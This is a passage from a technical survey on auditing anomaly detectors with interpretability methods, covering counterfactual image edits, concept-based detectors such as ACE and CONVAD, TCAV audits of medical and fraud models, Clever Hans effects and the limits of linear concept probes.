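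The generator receives the image x, a target score and a number k that selects one of several ways to change the image. It is trained to produce a realistic image that reaches the target score and differs from the original as little as possible, and to return the original unchanged if it already has that score. Training also requires a second network to identify k from the change, which forces different values of k to alter different things. The values of k have no names, so a person has to look at the results and decide what each one changes.

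In one experiment with coloured handwritten digits, an image was normal if the digit was red or was a 1 of any colour. Two edits showed both ways to make a green 7 normal. One removed the horizontal bar, leaving a green 1, and the other turned the 7 red. A heatmap of the same kind of anomaly marked only the bar, because colour has no location of its own.

To test whether the detector scores the changed images as normal, Liznerski and colleagues measured the AUROC between them and normal test images, which should ideally be 0.5 (chance level). For a detector trained to separate normal images from a large collection of unrelated ones, the AUROC was 0.48 on small photographs of objects and animals, 0.50 on traffic signs and 0.56 on coloured digits. On plain digits it was 0.72 to 0.78, so the detector still scored many changed digits as unusual. They suspect that normal digits vary too little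 for the generator to find several distinct normal versions.

A changed image can also pass the detector without having become normal. To test this, they trained new detectors with the changed images in place of the normal ones. On traffic signs the AUROC was 0.90, against 0.94 with real normal images, but on the small photographs it was only 0.59, against 0.96, even though the changed photographs had passed almost perfectly. The generator may have found changes that lower this detector's score without producing a convincing normal image, or the changed images may have been too alike to train on. Either way, a person should check that the change corresponds to something meaningful before drawing a conclusion from it.

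The most useful result for an auditor comes from a classifier with a known flaw, which Liznerski and colleagues trained to separate the normal coloured digits from anomalies that were all blue. Its AUROC on anomalies of every colour was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the detector trained with unrelated images. The generator produced roughly what a person would call normal for a blue zero, but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which suggests that the classifier had learned to react to blue rather than to anything abnormal. This explanation matches the flaw that the researchers had built in, though they judged the match by eye.

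The method worked worst on Deep SVDD, the one-class network, which was the only detector in the study trained without outside images. With this detector, the method's generator sometimes copied the anomaly. Deep SVDD also detected anomalies poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55 on the small photographs, so there may have been little to explain. Liznerski and colleagues leave subtle defects, such as those on industrial parts, to future work.

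The approach suits an auditor who doesn't know which concept to test, because the generator proposes the changes. An auditor who wants to test a particular concept can edit the image by hand instead, for example by drawing a scratch. Both methods show only how the detector treats the images tested. A detector that passes a red seven may still flag a red eight for some other reason.

### Detectors with named concepts built in

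Designers can also train a detector to predict named concepts from the start. In *Transparent Anomaly Detection via Concept-based Explanations*, Sevyeri, Sheth and colleagues (2023) add concepts to GOAD, a detector that trains on normal images only. GOAD applies a set of transformations, such as rotations, to each image and learns to group the results by transformation. An image is unusual if its transformed versions fall outside the right groups. Their version, ACE, also learns to predict concepts that people have labelled in the normal images, such as the features of a bird. It minimises

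L = αL_concepts + L_AD

where L_AD is GOAD's own objective and α sets the weight of the concepts.

Adding concepts did little harm to accuracy. The average AUROC rose from 0.667 to 0.676 for bird species, from 0.511 to 0.544 for tissue images from 13 types of cancer, and from 0.525 to 0.526 for faces. It fell for some classes, including one cancer type where it went from 0.41 to 0.38. When a stronger detector replaced GOAD, adding concepts raised the average from 0.624 to 0.648 on tissue and hardly changed it on birds and faces.

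Most of these detectors were close to chance on tissue, and some of the published numbers look wrong. One cancer type has the same pair of AUROC values as a species of blackbird, and the reported average concept accuracy for tissue, 83.14%, is lower than all 13 values it averages.

The concept predictions were about 90% accurate for birds, but this may overstate what the detectors learned, because each one trained on a single species. If nearly all the training birds have a black wing, a model can predict "black wing" without having learned to recognise one.

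How the concepts connect to the score matters more for an audit. ACE computes its concept predictions and its anomaly score from largely the same network, but it is unclear from the description whether the score depends on the predictions themselves. If it doesn't, a correct concept prediction shows that the network encodes the concept, but not whether it uses the concept to compute the score. Changing the predictions and recomputing the score would show whether the score depends on them. Sevyeri and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

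CONVAD, the detector in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses a concept bottleneck. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts c = g(x), then computes its output f(c) from these predictions alone. A person can overwrite a wrong concept prediction and see the new output at once.

CONVAD combines this with a second branch that does not use concepts for its decision. The second branch compares the features of two networks, one of which has learned to imitate the other on normal images only. Large differences indicate something unfamiliar. The final score is

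s = max(v, p)

where p is the probability of an anomaly according to the concept branch, and v is 1 if the visual branch raises an alarm and 0 if it does not. The concept branch determined the result in 88% to 91% of cases. In the remaining 9% to 12%, the list of concepts did not explain the decision. If the visual branch raises a false alarm, no correction to the concepts can remove it, because the maximum stays at 1.

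The loss in accuracy depends on the training data. On MVTec AD, CONVAD trained without real anomalies had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for PatchCore on the same small network. Adding one real example of each defect type raised CONVAD to 0.87, and training on all the available anomalies raised it to 0.96. Without real anomalies, the visual branch alone reached 0.90, so combining it with the concepts lowered the result. A learned combination of the two branches reached 0.91, but its decisions agreed with the concept branch 77% of the time, compared with 87% when CONVAD took the maximum of the two branches. The designers kept the maximum so that the explanations would match the decisions more often.

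They tested corrections on the version trained without real anomalies. Starting with the most uncertain predictions, they replaced each concept's predicted value with a high or low value according to its label. In most categories the AUROC rose steadily and came close to 1 once they had corrected more than half the concepts, but it fell for transistors and toothbrushes. They attribute the drop to the small number of concepts in these categories, since forcing each one to a fixed value then constrains the result too much.

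Another possible reason is that the correction erases information about other faults. The concept branch passes on continuous values rather than a yes or no, and training adjusts the concept predictions and the final output together, so a value named "bent lead" may also carry information about those faults. Sevyeri and colleagues mention this problem, called leakage, as a known weakness of concept bottlenecks. If it occurs here, the name of a concept describes only part of how its value affects the score.

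The gains in the other categories may be overstated. The "correct" labels came from a vision-language model that had been told whether each image was anomalous and which defect it showed, so correcting the concepts with these labels gives the detector some of the answer. An inspector with only the photograph would make more mistakes. In a check on hazelnuts, about 71% of the fault concepts that the model marked as present were actually present, and the model found about 72% of the fault concepts that were present.

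In a user study with 582 responses from 32 people, CONVAD's explanations helped users judge a prediction correctly in 73.5% of cases and misled them in 3.1%. For a detector that writes its explanations in sentences, the figures were 60.7% and 11.7%. The comparison is not exact, because people saw mostly different images for each detector and, of the two, only CONVAD's explanations came with a heatmap.

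### From a new detector to the one in use

In the concept branch of a concept bottleneck model, the output depends on the image only through the concept values, so the designers can calculate how much each value contributes. They still need to test whether a value means what its name suggests, for instance with photographs that differ only in a scratch.

None of this applies to a detector that a factory already has. CONVAD is a new model with its own weights, and ACE retrains the network with an added objective. Either may detect the same faults as the old detector while relying on different patterns. If the old detector reacts to a bright lamp and the new one to scratches, studying the new one won't reveal that the old one reacts to the lamp. The factory can replace its detector with one that has concepts built in, but it can't use the replacement to explain the old detector's alarms.

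To audit the existing detector, the factory has to edit that detector or the images it receives. With PatchCore, the auditor could remove the component of each residual along the scratch CAV, search for the nearest neighbours again and compare the new scores with the old ones. Suppose this lowers the scores of scratched parts by 20% on average and those of clean parts by 2%, while removing random directions lowers both by less than 1%. That would be good evidence that the scratch direction affects the score. If the scores of dented parts fell just as much as those of scratched parts, the direction would probably represent damage in general.

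## Audits of detectors in medicine, industry and finance

If no patterns were planted in the data, the main way to check an audit of a hospital or fraud model is to compare its result with what experts expect, but a flawed audit can also match those expectations.

*Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data* (Brenner, Knispel et al., 2024) audited a network that finds abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari et al., 2024) studied networks that diagnose heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs). *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser et al.) studied networks that tell melanoma from harmless moles. In finance, *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira et al., 2022) explained the scores of models that detect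 fraud in online purchases.

| Audit | Training data | Source of the concepts | Concept examples | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brenner and colleagues | 2,717 EEGs labelled normal or abnormal | Labelled events, an epileptologist, frequency bands, patients' age and sex | 75 per concept | Excerpts from a second hospital |
| Wagner and colleagues | Most of a collection of 21,799 ECGs with 23 diagnostic labels | Cardiologists' published rules, patients' age and sex | Not stated | Heatmaps |
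| Schwinghammer and colleagues | Three collections of photographs labelled melanoma or mole | A dermatologists' checklist | 96 to 392 per concept | None |
| Bento and colleagues | About 4.8 million purchases labelled fraudulent or legitimate | Fraud analysts | 2,643 purchases in all | None |

All of these models learned from labelled cases, including abnormal ones. None of the four audits covers a detector trained only on normal data, or an intrusion, malware or industrial-control detector.

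### Signs that doctors already look for

The EEG network takes one minute of recording as input and classified 85.1% of the test recordings correctly. Brenner and colleagues took six of their concepts from a public collection of short EEG segments, each with one of six labels. Three labels are for discharges typical of epilepsy, and the other three are for eye movements, artefacts and background activity, which occur in anyone's recording. For the contrast set, the researchers used recordings of unrelated patients. They resampled the examples 100 times and tested the network's last four layers.

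The TCAV scores for "abnormal" were significant in every layer for all three kinds of discharge. The harmless concepts' scores were mostly not significant, but a few were high in the final layers. Brenner and colleagues doubt that these high scores show real reliance on the harmless concepts, because some excerpts contained more than one kind of event and the probes for these concepts were the least accurate.

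The excerpts varied in length, while the contrast recordings all lasted a minute, so a probe could partly have learned to recognise short recordings. This probably does not explain the main result, because the three discharges also passed in every layer when the contrast set consisted of the other kinds of event, which were excerpts too.

The choice of contrast set mattered more for brain rhythms. Brenner and colleagues built concepts for five frequency bands, first by filtering real recordings and then by simulating waves. With ordinary recordings as the contrast, only the two slowest bands, delta (1–3 Hz) and theta (4–7 Hz), were significant. With the other bands as the contrast, theta remained significant in every layer, delta was no longer significant, and the three faster bands had high scores in some layers. An auditor could therefore report that the network responds to theta waves,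 but would need to name the contrast set when reporting the delta finding because the result depends on it.

As a further check, an epileptologist in Aachen labelled recordings from 45 patients in the same way. Spikes and sharp waves were the only kind of discharge common enough there to test, and they again had consistently high scores. The result does not depend on one hospital's excerpts, but the check used the same network and type of probe. Removing the spikes from abnormal recordings and rerunning the network would have tested more directly whether the network uses them.

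Wagner and colleagues took their concepts from written diagnostic rules, which software can apply to any ECG. Under one rule, a QRS complex (the sharp spike in each heartbeat) that lasts at least 120 milliseconds suggests a left bundle branch block, a fault that delays the signal to the left side of the heart. Another rule uses the combined height of two waves to detect an enlarged left ventricle, and a third uses abnormal Q-waves as a sign of an earlier heart attack.

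For each disease, they chose the rule that agreed best with the diagnostic labels. This makes a positive result more likely, because a network that predicts the labels well will probably respond to whatever correlates most strongly with them.

They trained two types of network, one shallow and one deep, ten times each and fitted ten CAVs to every trained network. This gave 100 TCAV scores for each combination of network type, layer, concept and diagnosis. They counted a concept as consistently used only if three conditions held:

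- The probe was more than 70% accurate.
- The middle half of the TCAV scores spanned less than 0.25.
- That range did not include 0.5.

The last condition excludes weak effects that would pass a significance test. If TCAV scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the middle half of the scores falls between about 0.45 and 0.59. That range includes 0.5, and more runs would not narrow it.

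Retraining also shows whether a finding holds for a type of network or only for one set of weights. But a hospital that has installed one network needs results for that network, and an average over ten others could hide its faults. The scores also leave out some of the sampling noise, because Wagner and colleagues redrew only the contrast examples for each CAV.

All three disease concepts met the conditions for the matching diagnosis in nearly every layer of both network types. Wide QRS complexes and abnormal Q-waves also consistently lowered the output for "normal". This result comes closest to an audit of an anomaly detector, because one minus the "normal" output could serve as an anomaly score. The wave-height rule did not consistently lower the "normal" output, which makes sense because many healthy people also meet that rule.

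Wagner and colleagues first checked which heatmaps to trust, then compared these results with them. For the check, they trained networks to predict the height of one wave in one lead (one of the 12 traces of an ECG), so a sound heatmap should highlight that wave. Of four methods, only the simplest put the most weight near the right wave in all six tests, and Grad-CAM, the most popular method in ECG research, failed. The simplest method shows the size of the gradient at each point.

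The heatmaps partly agreed with the probes. For earlier heart attacks, they highlighted the Q-waves in the expected leads. For an enlarged ventricle, they highlighted one of the two waves in the rule but barely highlighted the other. For the bundle branch block, they highlighted the correct lead but could not show whether the width of the spike mattered, which the concept probe tested.

Both methods rely on gradients of the same networks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a test on edited recordings would be. The rules make such a test fairly easy to design. For example, an auditor could widen the QRS complex in normal recordings from 90 to 130 milliseconds and check whether the "normal" output falls.

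### Age and sex

A heatmap cannot highlight age or sex because neither has a specific location in an ECG recording, but a concept probe can test for them. In both types of ECG network, the concept "female" consistently raised the output for "normal". Wagner and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the training data, where the proportion of normal recordings differs between women and men. The concept "over 75" raised the outputs for several diseases in some layers. Doctors may accept age as a risk factor, but they need to know whether the network uses it in a diagnosis that is supposed to be based on the heartbeat.

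In the EEG audit, sex had no consistent effect, but this is weak evidence that the network ignores sex, because the probes for sex and age were hardly better than guessing. The concept "60 or older" was significant in some layers despite its poor probe. Brenner and colleagues mention the slight overrepresentation of older patients in the training data as a possible cause, but warn that the network may not encode age reliably. The 70% accuracy condition from the ECG audit would probably have excluded both concepts.

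A finding about sex can also reveal a fault in the labels. Wagner and colleagues clustered the heatmaps for one type of heart attack and found a group of milder cases. In the shallow network, 69% of this group were women, compared with 53% of all recordings with that label. The network gave the group an average probability of 0.27 for the broader class of heart attack and 0.41 for "normal". A closer look at ten of the women's recordings suggested that doctors today would call them normal variants, although they met the diagnostic standard in use when the data were collected. The concept "female" had raised this network's output for the same class, so the probe result may reflect an outdated standard rather than a real difference in disease.

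### Photographs from another hospital

A model that performs well in one hospital often does worse in another, where the cameras and settings differ. Schwinghammer and colleagues asked whether TCAV scores also change. They trained 48 networks, using 16 designs on each of three collections of skin photographs, and computed TCAV scores for every network on all three collections.

The eight concepts came from a checklist that dermatologists use, and included irregular streaks and a blue-white veil. The examples came from a separate image collection labelled for these features. Schwinghammer and colleagues trained 20 CAVs per concept and network. On held-out images from that collection, the probes had an average F1 score of 0.705, compared with 0.510 for probes trained on random labels. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

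To compare so many results, they averaged the TCAV scores into a "concept detection score". Irregular streaks suggest melanoma, so the TCAV score for streaks should be near 1 for the melanoma output and near 0 for the mole output. Before averaging, they subtracted from 1 each score that should be near 0. A concept detection score of 1 means every concept pushes the output in the direction the checklist implies.

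These scores hardly depended on which collection supplied the test photographs. The medians differed by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. For individual networks the largest difference was 0.238, though most of the worst cases were below 0.1. The training data mattered more, and networks trained on one of the three collections consistently had the lowest median scores. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that a change of hospital has little effect on TCAV explanations.

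The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because every CAV came from the same labelled collection and only the photographs used to compute the derivatives changed. The three test collections had no concept labels, so nobody could check whether a streak probe still detected streaks in them.

The choice of layer may also explain some of the stability. The CAVs came from just after the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network. If only a single linear layer followed, the gradient of each output would be the same for every photograph. Every TCAV score would then be 0 or 1, and changing the camera could not alter it.

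A one-class detector lacks this protection because its gradient depends on where the input lies relative to the centre. For example, suppose a detector has its centre at (0, 0) and the CAV for "scratched" is (1, 0). For a flagged part with activations (0.5, 3), the derivative of the anomaly score along the CAV is 1. If a new lamp shifts the first activation by −1, the activations become (−0.5, 3) and the derivative becomes −1. The anomaly score stays at 9.25, but if all flagged parts behaved this way, the TCAV score would fall from 1 to 0.

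Stable TCAV scores also don't mean that a model still works. Schwinghammer and colleagues contrast these scores with accuracy, which generalises poorly between hospitals. A network could keep responding to streaks in the expected direction while missing more melanomas, so a hospital would still need labelled local cases to check for missed melanomas.

### A surrogate for a fraud model

The best fraud model in Bento and colleagues' study consists of decision trees, which have no hidden layer to probe and no useful gradient. The researchers therefore trained a neural network, ConceptDistil, to imitate the model's score using concepts. This leaves the fraud model unchanged, which matters commercially because a fraud model with concepts built in caught only 60.6% of fraud at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 68.3% for the trees and 65.6% for an ordinary neural network.

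ConceptDistil first predicts the probability cᵢ that each of six concepts is present, including "suspicious delivery", "suspicious device" and "good customer history". A second part computes a weight αᵢ for each concept. The imitated score is

ŝ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) cᵢ(x)

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Training minimises λL_score + (1 − λ)L_concepts. The first term penalises differences from the fraud model's score, the second penalises wrong concept predictions, and λ sets the balance between them.

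Fraud analysts first labelled the concepts in 2,643 purchases. Bento and colleagues used 1,934 of these to train a "teacher" model for each concept, then used the teachers to label about 460,000 more purchases. The teachers also received information the fraud model does not have, such as which fraud rules a purchase had triggered and what human reviewers had decided. On 506 purchases that the analysts had labelled for testing, the teachers' average AUROC was 0.757.

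Bento and colleagues measure fidelity as 100% minus the average difference between the two scores, which both run from 0 to 1. They compared several ways of training:

| Training method | Fidelity to the trees | Fidelity to the neural network | Concept AUROC (trees / network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and score together | 91.4% | 97.1% | 0.764 / 0.772 |
| Concepts first, then score | 88.1% | 94.7% | 0.781 / 0.781 |
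| Score only, without concepts | 93.3% | 98.4% | – |

A fidelity of 91.4% means an average error of 0.086, which is enough to move many purchases across a threshold. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the original scores vary. If half the purchases scored 0.1 and half scored 0.3, a surrogate that always output 0.2 would have a fidelity of 90% without explaining why the scores differ. Bento and colleagues do not report the fidelity of a constant output.

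High fidelity would not show that the fraud model uses the concepts either, because ConceptDistil computes the weights from all the details of the purchase. Suppose two purchases both have a probability of 0.9 for "suspicious delivery" and 0.1 for "suspicious device". Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.82, and swapping them gives 0.18. The concept probabilities are the same, so the scores differ only because of the weights, which can depend on details that no concept describes.

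The formula also cannot count a concept as evidence against fraud, because no weight can be negative. Analysts found "good customer history" in 28% of legitimate purchases but only 14% of fraudulent ones, so it should lower a fraud score. Instead, a probability of 0.9 with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.45. An analyst reading the explanation could take a customer's good history as a reason for suspicion.

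The study uses the analysts' test labels to check whether ConceptDistil recognises the concepts, but it doesn't check whether the fraud model responds to them. An auditor could test this by changing the delivery address in a set of purchases from suspicious to ordinary, running the original trees again and comparing the fall in score with ConceptDistil's explanation.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

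Heatmaps give the best evidence of what detectors trained on normal data respond to. Two studies test for the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's gestures. A detector shows this effect if it flags a defective part because of something other than the defect.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* compares a detector's heatmaps with the pixels that annotators marked as defective. Its Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus the cosine similarity between heatmap and annotation, so it is high when a detector catches the defects but responds to the wrong pixels. For toothbrushes, a one-class network had an AUROC of 0.96 and a Clever Hans score of 0.76, so the similarity was only 0.20. For bottles, an autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.95 and a Clever Hans score of 0.69.

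A detector can get a high Clever Hans score even when it relies on the right features. Suppose a stain covers 100 pixels and the detector responds equally to the 20 pixels along its edge and to nothing else. The cosine similarity is then only 0.45, so with an AUROC of 0.95 the Clever Hans score would be 0.50. Auditors have to inspect individual heatmaps to recognize such cases.

In one photograph of a bottle with a large contaminated area in the middle, the autoencoder's score came mostly from fine details near the rim. On a broken zipper, the one-class network responded mainly to the border between the fabric and the background. On wood with small holes, a kernel density estimator responded mainly to the grain.

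The study attributes these errors to how each detector works rather than to accidental patterns in the data. In images with very many pixels, the distances to all training examples become similar, so a kernel density estimator roughly measures the distance to the average image. Wood grain differs from that average in every photograph. The autoencoder could reconstruct the contamination more easily than the details at the rim, so the reconstruction error was larger at the rim. A one-class network discards some of the information in the image, which may include the defect. Training on additional normal photographs would not correct these errors. Averaging the three detectors' scores gave a lower AUROC than the one-class network alone but also a weaker Clever Hans effect.

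Kauffmann and colleagues went further in their later study, where heatmaps had revealed a pixel-distance detector's reliance on fine detail that smoother resizing removes. They added a blur at the input so that the detector could not use this detail. Average F1 scores on five product categories were:

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Original resizing with blur | Smoother resizing with blur |
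|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distances | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

This is stronger evidence than any of the four concept audits provides, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure, then produced it and largely prevented it. The drop in F1 also depended on how the detector adds up pixel differences. With absolute differences, which give small background differences more weight than squared differences do, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74. With fourth powers, which give them less weight, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.83. The blur suits these five categories, but it could hide defects such as hairline cracks.

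The same study found Clever Hans effects in networks that other models build on. One such network was trained on medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate overall but had a false positive rate of 40% on the more varied of its two data sources. The network represented pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar because both had text printed on them. An anomaly detector that measures distances in this network's activations could likewise treat unusual lettering as a sign of disease.

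A concept probe could test whether a detector responds to printed text on X-rays. The auditor would add text to half of a set of normal X-rays, train a concept activation vector for "text" and check whether the anomaly score increases along that vector. Heatmaps can show that a detector responds to the corner of an image, but an auditor would have to look through many of them to establish that text is the cause. A probe gives one result for the whole set, and the auditor can also use it to compare text with other marks in the same place.

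In the bottle example, though, a probe might have misled the auditor. If the autoencoder can rebuild the contamination, its code probably contains information about it, so a contamination probe could be very accurate. The auditor might then conclude that the detector works as intended, even though the rim caused the alarm. Painting out the contamination and recomputing the score would reveal the mistake.

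A probe would probably also have missed the reliance on fine detail. Few auditors would think of testing the resizing method as a concept, and even those who did might find no usable direction. The pixel-distance detector has no hidden layers, so the probe would have to work on the pixels themselves. Fine detail makes a given pixel brighter in one photograph and darker in another, and these differences largely cancel in the average, leaving almost no consistent direction for a CAV to represent. Blurring the photographs and comparing the scores is a simpler and more reliable way to test this kind of suspicion.

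## Concepts that are hard to represent

In the EEG audit, the probes for age and sex did barely better than guessing. A probe can fail like this for three reasons. The examples may define the concept badly, for instance because the inspectors who sorted the photographs disagreed about what counts as a scratch. The probe may be too simple for the way the detector encodes the concept. Or the detector may not encode the concept at all. Only the last reason is a finding about the detector, and even a detector that doesn't encode scratches may catch scratched parts.

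### How well networks and people recognise concepts

Explaining that a network recognised a bathroom by its shower assumes that showers are easier to learn than bathrooms. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tested this assumption with linear probes on an ImageNet network. It compared probes for concepts from Broden, a large image collection labelled with objects, parts, colours and textures, with a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Both were scored by normalised average precision, which is high when the top-ranked images show the concept and is adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, the medians were 2.3% for visual attributes and 65.9% for species. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, higher than all five of the concepts that mattered most in explaining them, which ranged from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen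 doors.

These percentages look worse than the accuracies in most probe tests because they are calculated for rare concepts, with each scene appearing in one image in 365. For example, a probe might recognise 80% of scratched parts and mistake 5% of clean parts for scratched ones. With equal numbers of scratched and clean parts, its accuracy is 87.5%, and 94% of the parts it marks as scratched are scratched. If only one part in 365 has a scratch, that share falls to about 4%. An auditor can accept this if they need only a CAV, but not if they want to pick scratched parts out of a day's production.

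The measurements also don't identify the cause of a low value. For "shower", the cause could be photographs in which the shower is tiny, the linear probe or the network. The paper recommends using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain. That rule suits someone explaining a classifier's decisions, but an auditor who applied it to a detector might drop the concepts for faults that the detector misses.

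The vector a probe learns depends on the training photographs as well as the concept. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* trained concept activation vectors (CAVs) for 32 concepts on two parts of the Broden dataset, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes worked well on both, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08, close to the 0 expected of unrelated directions, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. The paper also tested a method that names the concept each neuron responds to. For 60 of 123 neurons, the names from the two datasets were very different. One neuron was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. These differences probably arise because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the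 ADE20k images.

The paper therefore advises taking concept examples from data similar to the network's training data. An auditor can only partly follow this advice for a detector trained on clean parts, since the training data should contain no scratches. The auditor can still match everything else, including the part model, the camera and the lamp.

People have trouble with concepts too. The same paper divided 125 people from an online labour platform among four kinds of explanation. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts appeared in a picture and then guessed which of four scenes a classifier had predicted. The fourth group guessed from example pictures of each scene:

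| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The paper's upper limit of 32 is supported mostly by these preferences, because recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts. The participants knew little about machine learning, and developers might accept longer lists.

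The recognition rates also matter to an auditor because people sort the photographs into the concept and contrast sets. If a fifth of the "clean" parts have scratches that nobody noticed, the difference between the two means shrinks by a fifth. On test sets of equal size with the same labelling errors, a probe that recognised every scratch would appear only 90% accurate.

### Rare, scattered and missing patterns

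With few positive cases, a failed test provides little evidence. Suppose an auditor tests a probe on ten scratched and ten clean parts. A probe with chance accuracy would get at least 14 of the 20 right about 6% of the time, so the auditor should require 15 to keep the false-positive rate below 5%. But a probe with a true accuracy of 70% would reach 15 only about 42% of the time. The CAV also varies more with so few examples.

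Other patterns are spread over time. A worn bearing may warm up by a tenth of a degree an hour, so that each reading looks normal and only the rise over several days is suspicious. *C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trend does not belong to any one point or stretch of a signal, so explanations that score individual points spread it over all of them. A probe can also miss the trend if its layer covers too short a span. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) reports that in InceptionTime, a network design for time series, ten blocks of layers let 343 time steps influence one activation. At one reading a minute, that is less than six hours, in which the bearing warms by about half a degree. The auditor should look for the drift in a layer that combines the whole series.

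A pattern can also extend over several records. Someone testing a stolen card might make five small payments before a large one. If the detector scores each payment without any information about earlier ones, a small payment by the thief can produce the same activations as a small payment by the cardholder, and no probe could tell them apart. The auditor can discover this without a probe by checking which inputs the detector receives.

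Some concepts are also hard to represent because they depend on context. A payment at midnight is normal for a nurse on night shifts but unusual for a customer who always shops at noon, so the examples of "unusual hour for this customer" have no hour in common. If one activation encodes the hour of the payment and another encodes the customer's usual hour, the concept depends on how far apart the two hours are, regardless of which is later, and a linear probe cannot measure that.

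A fault can also be something missing, such as a screw. If the screw always belongs in the same place and the network encodes it, "missing screw" is the opposite direction to "screw". But PatchCore may give a missing screw a low anomaly score, because the bare metal in its place resembles bare metal elsewhere on normal parts and so has a close neighbour in the memory bank. A broader concept such as "something is missing" is harder to probe, since a missing screw and a missing label may change different activations.

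### Concepts without a single direction

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, names two assumptions behind concept vectors: a flat boundary separates the activations of different concepts, and one vector captures most of a concept's meaning. Networks have no particular reason to meet either of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with a classifier of tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Give the animals these activations:

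| | Activations | Striped |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the classifier can identify every animal correctly, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference between their means is zero and there is no CAV for "striped".

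A linear probe is more likely to miss a concept the detector uses when the detector measures distance. For example, a scratch might look bright on dark paint and dark on bare metal. Suppose an activation is 2 for bright scratches, −2 for dark ones and 0 for clean parts, and the anomaly score is its square. Both kinds of scratch then raise the score from 0 to 4. If there are equal numbers of each, the difference in mean activation between scratched and clean parts is zero. The best linear classifier detects only one kind, so its accuracy is 75% when half the parts are scratched.

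Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region (CAR), the part of activation space where concept examples are denser than contrast examples. For activations h, the concept density is

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, a) over the concept set − average of κ(h, a) over the contrast set

where κ is a kernel, a function that is large when two points are close together. With κ(h, a) = exp(−‖h − a‖²), the density is about 0.48 at both 2 and −2, and about −0.98 at 0. Both kinds of scratch fall inside the region and clean parts fall outside. In practice, a support vector machine with such a kernel draws the boundary, because it does not have to compare each new input with every example.

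Crabbé and van der Schaar compared this kernel probe with a linear one on networks that classify handwritten digits, bird species, and normal and abnormal heartbeats, using 200 concept examples and 200 contrast examples. The kernel probe was clearly more accurate, especially in the later layers. Linear separation is easier in early layers partly because they have more dimensions.

They also propose a TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs that lie inside the concept region. In the layer before the output, they correlated TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of each class that shows the concept:

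| Network | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV is meant to measure how the output responds to a concept, not how common the concept is. For a detector, a TCAR score of 0.7 would mean that 70% of the flagged parts have activations like those of scratched parts, but it would not show that the scratches raised their anomaly scores. To test that, the auditor could use the gradient of the density as a local direction towards the nearest scratched examples. In the example with bright and dark scratches, the gradient points towards higher activations from 1 and lower activations from −1, and the anomaly score rises in both directions.

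Walker still uses a single vector, but fits it to pairs of examples that lie opposite each other across the boundary between two concepts. In a small digit network, a step along this vector almost always raised the output for the intended digit more than a step along the CAV did. The method would not help with the bright and dark scratches, because the pairs for bright scratches point in the opposite direction from the pairs for dark ones.

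A flexible probe may learn the concept on its own. Kernel classifiers can recognise handwritten digits directly from the pixels, without any network, so high accuracy on a layer's activations may only show that the layer passes on the image. A permutation test cannot rule this out, because it shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but not that training put it there.

Even a linear probe can score well because of information already in the inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Linear probes were then 90% to 100% accurate at recognising the five grades doctors give these tumours, and the researchers concluded that the network had discovered the grades by itself. But the grade follows from two scores that are among the network's inputs. An untrained network might preserve these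 scores well enough for a probe to work out the grade, so a comparison with one is needed to show how much training added.

### Concepts for time series

Photographs of scratches are easy to sort by eye, but hours of sensor readings are not. Three recent methods avoid hand-sorted examples, each by a different route:

| Method | Where the concepts come from | How it measures importance |
|---|---|---|
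| ECATS | Logical formulas about the signal | Attention weights in a purpose-built detector |
| ECLAD-ts | Clusters of the network's own activations | Gradient of the output at the time steps in each cluster |
| C-SHAP | Components of the signal, such as its trend | Change in output when a component is removed |

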